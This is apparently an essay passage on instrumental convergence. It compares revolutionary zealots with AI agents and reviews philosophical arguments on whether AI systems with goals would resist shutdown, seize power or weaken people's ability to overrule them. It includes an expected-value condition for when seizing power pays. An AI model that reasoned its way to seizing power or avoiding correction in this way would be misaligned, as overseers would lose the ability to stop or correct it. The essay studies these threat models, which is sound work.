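Survival usually widens the range of outcomes an agent can bring about without removing any, because a living agent could usually get what would have happened if it had died by doing nothing. Free information is similar, because the agent can always ignore it. Money and computing power come closer to improving an agent's chances whatever it wants, and if they do, it will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get them.

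Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with random goals will choose. Suppose an agent facing ten possible outcomes must choose between two kinds of power. A veto lets it rule out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. A boost lets it raise one outcome to 25 per cent and leaves the others at about 8 per cent each.

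An agent that hates one outcome and is equally happy with the rest should take the veto, which guarantees it a good result. An agent that wants only one outcome should take the boost, because the veto would leave that outcome with only an 11 per cent chance. Zealots resemble the second agent. Lenin wanted the power to bring about one kind of Russia, while many of the moderate socialists mainly wanted to prevent a civil war, so Lenin and the moderates could both value power and still disagree about which position offered more of it.

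Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, removes this problem because it includes both the veto and the boost. No agent can do better, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. How much risk an agent should take to get it depends on how well the agent would do without it. Suppose all ten outcomes are equally likely without absolute power, and a failed attempt to get it would leave the agent with nothing. The agent that wants only one outcome starts with a 10 per cent chance of success, so it should make the attempt whenever it is more than 10 per cent likely to work. The agent that hates only one outcome already has a 90 per cent chance of a good result, so it should try only if the attempt is more than 90 per cent likely to work.

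Tarsney expects the theory to predict much less in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people have rivals, and where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet private life. Every historical zealot lived in such a world. The ambition of the Bolsheviks and the restraint of the Mensheviks are therefore both weak tests of what agents would do if near-absolute power were within reach.

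He also leaves open when gaining power means taking it from others. He imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all want the same toppings, but each would give way to any suggestion, so each has absolute power over the pizza and nobody loses by it. Once people want different things and won't give way, one person's power to get a result depends on others being unable to stop it, and most political power is of this kind.

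### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow is more sceptical in *Instrumental Divergence*. He grants that many things would be useful to have, but denies that agents will therefore pursue them. Being a billionaire would help him, yet he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values his time more than the money and would probably fail anyway. Gallow rejects the reply that a superintelligent agent could get rich with few drawbacks. He points out that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can say the drawbacks would be few without assuming something about the agent's desires.

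Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia with random desires. He proves that in a one-off choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them is taking over the world. This is consistent with the theorems about keeping options open, which concern choices that lead to further choices. The agent with the two rooms, for example, often turns right because it can then pick the better of two places.

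Gallow also lets Sia care about how an outcome comes about. She can treat a republic won by election and one won by coup as different outcomes, and she may prefer either.

A zealot who cares only whether the republic is established is more like the agent with the two rooms, which cares only where it ends up. Someone who believes a coup would spoil the republic it founded may refuse power even though it would give him more options. Montseny objected to an anarchist dictatorship for a similar reason.

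Gallow does find three tendencies in Sia's choices. First, she is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The effect is small: in his illustration with three acts, she has only a 38 per cent chance of choosing the most predictable one and a 29 per cent chance of choosing the least predictable. Second, in many decisions she tends to keep her current desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that will make her take one particular prize. If each of the three possible results is equally likely to be the one she now likes best, she will keep her desires two times out of three. This second tendency supports what Omohundro expected of his chess robot.

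Finally, when one choice leads to others, Sia tends to prefer acts that may give her more choices later, much as the other theorems predict. Gallow gives an example to show that this doesn't guarantee self-preservation. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Most plans begin with a round of roulette, so if her desires are random, she will usually play. Gallow also doubts that removing people would leave her more choices, because other agents tend to force new decisions on her.

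Sia may be more likely to do one thing than another and still be unlikely to do it. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but the chance that anyone will say 500,000,000 is still tiny.

Gallow's results depend on the assumption that how much Sia likes one possible world is no evidence of how much she likes any other, which seems unrealistic for most goals. Someone who wants a thousand paperclips will probably like very many worlds for the same reason, and steel would help bring about nearly all of them. When readers online disputed his choice of random desires, Gallow asked which probabilities they would use instead. That is a fair question, and it is just as hard for people who predict that AI will seek power. The answer depends on which goals AI systems tend to acquire, and we can't learn that from a theorem about random goals.

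Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a more basic problem, which is that arguments for convergence need an account of what it means to promote a goal. If any increase in a goal's probability counts as promoting it, then a coup that raises the chance of a classless society from one in a million to two in a million promotes that goal, but hardly anyone would think this is a reason to stage the coup.

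### From avoiding shutdown to ruling

One of Thorstad's three objections to the theorem of Turner and colleagues is that it mainly concerns shutdown. An agent can resist shutdown without wanting to rule people, even though wanting to rule them would give it a reason to resist. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents which avoid shutdown would then gather resources at others' expense, but Thorstad thinks they give little argument for this.

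He also thinks the threat would be easy to remove if it really came from counting options. Designers could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. In the simplified example, adding six dreams would make nine final places, and a dream would be the best of them in two thirds of the reassignments, so most agents would choose to dream.

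A defender could answer that a sensible agent would see the dreams as nearly the same and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy for this answer but points out that it abandons the counting argument. The prediction then depends on the agent caring about things outside its dreams. That is plausible for an agent that people build to do useful work, but it is an assumption about the agent's goals.

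Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearranged versions of them. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces someone who thinks robbery is mildly good. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, but it doesn't make Thorstad more likely to commit a crime, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random. He thinks training could also give a machine values that aren't random. The theorem may still be relevant to whatever part of a system's goals training leaves to chance, and nobody knows how large that part will be.

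### Is the zealot the exception?

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) says he would not rob a bank, however useful the money, because he has other goals too. He applies the same reasoning to survival. Staying switched on may help an agent with one of its goals and still be the wrong choice if the agent also respects what people want.

Thorstad describes two kinds of AI for which this protection would fail. One gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. The other values some goal so highly that progress toward it would outweigh that harm, which he calls "rapid swamping". Zealots, with their very large V, are the best human example of rapid swamping.

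Zealots meet the theory's conditions better than most people do, but not perfectly. Many have scruples that no ideal can outweigh, and some have ideals that would lose their value for them if they ruled. A zealot also has no reason to seek power if he thinks the time is wrong.

Zealots are also rare, which suggests that evolution and upbringing don't easily produce a mind with one overriding goal. If people's many attachments usually keep their ambition in check, AI systems that acquire a similarly wide range of values should usually be safe in this respect too. But the rarity of zealots is evidence only about how human minds develop. A company could train an AI system hard on a single measure of success, which no parent could do to a child.

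A few zealots can also be enough to do harm. Suppose that each AI model developers train has a one in a thousand chance of having an overriding goal of this kind. Among a thousand systems trained separately, the chance that at least one has the goal is 63 per cent. If the thousand systems are all copies of a single model, the chance is only 0.1 per cent, but if one has the goal, they all do. Human movements have never had to deal with that, because a leader's children and followers don't inherit his exact priorities.

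### Comparing people with machines

People have an evolved liking for rank, as LeCun and Zador stressed, and AI systems don't. Some of the ambition historians see probably comes from this liking, so the human record would lead us to overestimate how much ambition goals alone produce. Even the best human cases are weaker evidence as a result, because a historian can show that a leader had good reasons to seek power but can't test whether he would have sought it without that liking.

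Rival human factions share many values. Lenin and the Mensheviks both wanted to feed workers and end poverty, and even enemies usually put some value on each other's lives. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that a state can seek power without destroying every competing state, partly because it may care somewhat about the people who live there. An AI with no such concern would have less reason to stop, so the human record may understate how far it would go. The record may instead overstate this if training gives an AI more concern for everyone than political rivals have for each other.

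Human leaders also depend on allies. Lenin had to persuade a committee before he could act, and Weber thought that any leader has to give his followers rewards that aren't part of the ideal. A system that can run thousands of copies of itself might staff its own government and pay nobody, which would remove a restraint that has applied to every human ruler. For now, though, AI systems need people to supply their electricity and chips. Such a system would therefore have a reason to keep people willing to help, even if it cared only about its goal. Bostrom's hypothetical AI that calculates pi, for example, cooperates as long as doing so yields more decimals.

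Mortality makes people less patient and also limits what they gain from power. A revolutionary of fifty can't wait forty years for a better opportunity, so he may gamble on a poor one. A system that expects to keep running can wait, so it is less likely to make a reckless early attempt. But a model that expects its makers to replace it within months has the same reason to hurry as the revolutionary. A system that expects to keep running would also gain more by winning. If each year of the ideal is worth 5 and a ruler expects to protect it for 20 years, V is 100. For a system that could protect it for 200 years, V is 1,000, the same as the zealot's figure. This assumes that the ideal would end with the ruler and that distant years count fully.

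Poor odds restrain people too. Most revolutionaries have good reason to expect prison or death, and nobody has ever had a realistic chance of controlling the whole world. Carlsmith's case of an AI that could take over easily has no real human counterpart, so human restraint is weak evidence about what such an AI would do. It is better evidence about less capable systems, which also face a real risk of failure.

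The human record could understate or overstate the danger from AI, depending on machines' moral inhibitions. If machines lack such inhibitions, it understates the danger. Thorstad doubts that modern systems will lack them, because language models understand moral instructions well. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine that it was superintelligent and had the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it answered that it would not, because its goal was to relieve suffering.

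That answer shows that the model understood the moral objection, but zealots usually understand such objections too. Robespierre spoke eloquently against the death penalty in 1791, two years before the Terror. What an agent does under pressure is better evidence than how it explains itself, and most agents in the recent experiments left forbidden shortcuts alone when nothing else would work. Tarsney notes that if we knew nothing about an agent, we should think it as likely to be drawn to power for its own sake as to be averse to it. Developers try to train in the aversion, so real systems should lean toward it to the extent that the training works.

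Human writing is a greater source of ambition for AI systems than it was for any earlier zealot. AI systems learn from enormous amounts of it, very probably including Lenin's letters and Robespierre's speeches, along with many stories about machines that take over. A system may therefore have learned the argument for seizing power before it has any goal that would give it a reason to do so. It has also learned Luxemburg's and Kautsky's replies. Which side it favors probably depends on its later training.

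Language models learn from human writing, which makes the comparison between people and AI weaker as evidence. If two kinds of mind reached the same conclusion independently, that would suggest that the conclusion follows from having goals. But a language model that argues like Lenin may only be imitating him. Its behavior would count as independent support only if it sought power when doing so served its goal and stopped when it didn't, including in situations unlike any in its training data.

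### When nobody shares the goal

Human factions that share an ideal are usually wrong to think that only they can achieve it, but an AI could be right to think this about a goal that nobody else shares. If no person or institution is pursuing that goal, the chance that others would achieve it (q_other) really may be close to zero, and a more intelligent AI would see this more clearly.

The usual remedies for zealotry would then fail. Showing a party that its rivals are better than it thinks can change its decision, but there would be nothing similar to show the AI. The AI would also have no equally devoted ally to step aside for, except perhaps a copy of itself. This is a serious reason to think history understates the danger, because many people who might have seized power held back after noticing that others would serve the cause nearly as well.

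But people can serve a goal without sharing it. A baker feeds customers without caring whether they in particular eat. A chess robot that wants strong opponents could find plenty of people happy to play it and pay for its electricity. The agent's choice therefore depends on how much of its goal it can get if it leaves people in charge. If X is that amount, an attempt to seize power is worthwhile when p(q_us V − X) is greater than C + (1 − p)F. With V at 100 and F at 20, the agent should leave people in charge if X is at least the amount in the last column.

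| Chance of taking power (p) | Chance of then achieving the goal (q_us) | Harm on the way (C) | X needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 10 | 47 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 60 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 100 |

When success is uncertain, people need to give an agent only a fifth of what it wants to make cooperation its better choice. If the agent can take power easily, without violating any inhibition, and is then certain to achieve its goal, people must give it everything it wants. Trade and partial agreement therefore protect people best against agents of moderate ability, which are also the agents most like human factions.

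A limited goal can be fully satisfied. Gallow's example is an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Developing new technology or hoarding resources would delay the milk. Most jobs that companies now give AI agents are limited in roughly this way. An agent might still keep checking endlessly whether it has finished, as Bostrom's maker of 32 paperclips might, but it has little reason to if it is satisfied with being fairly sure.

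The other reply is that AI systems won't have goals that nobody shares, because people train them. Thorstad discusses a simple program that learned to open chests with keys and then, when keys were plentiful, collected them and ignored the chests. He thinks a system that has learned from nearly all areas of human knowledge is much less likely to make such a mistake, and even less likely to make a catastrophic one. This is plausible for goals as strange as hoarding keys. If he is right, most AI systems would, like human factions, have rivals who want much the same things.

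That would make the asymmetry less important but would not remove the danger, because the Bolsheviks also shared most of their values with the people they shut out of power. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that even a benevolent agent has some reason to weaken people's power to overrule it if it regards its goal as settled and sees no value in correction. Luxemburg's answer to Lenin applies here too, because a government or machine that expects to make mistakes should want people to be able to stop it.

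### What one pure case would prove

Suppose historians found a leader who had clearly sought power only as a means. He did not enjoy command, would gladly have served under a more capable comrade, and gave up office as soon as it stopped helping the cause. His case would show that a real mind, with limited time and imperfect information, can get from an ideal to a seizure of power by reasoning alone. It would also count against LeCun's claim that derived goals are much weaker than built-in ones, since the derived goal would have been strong enough to make him risk his life.

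Failing to find a leader who sought power only for the sake of a cause would prove much less than finding one. Every human has evolved appetites, so we would expect to find no pure cases even if goals alone could produce ambition. A machine without those appetites might still derive the same ambition from its goals.

Neither result would show how likely AI systems are to seek power. That depends on how often training produces goals that outweigh everything else, how often systems with such goals conclude that people stand in the way, and how often they get a realistic chance to act. We cannot estimate any of these from one leader. Even if historians examined 20 leaders chosen at random and found one pure case, the true share of pure cases among leaders could plausibly be from 0.1 to 25 per cent. A larger sample would narrow that range only for human leaders.
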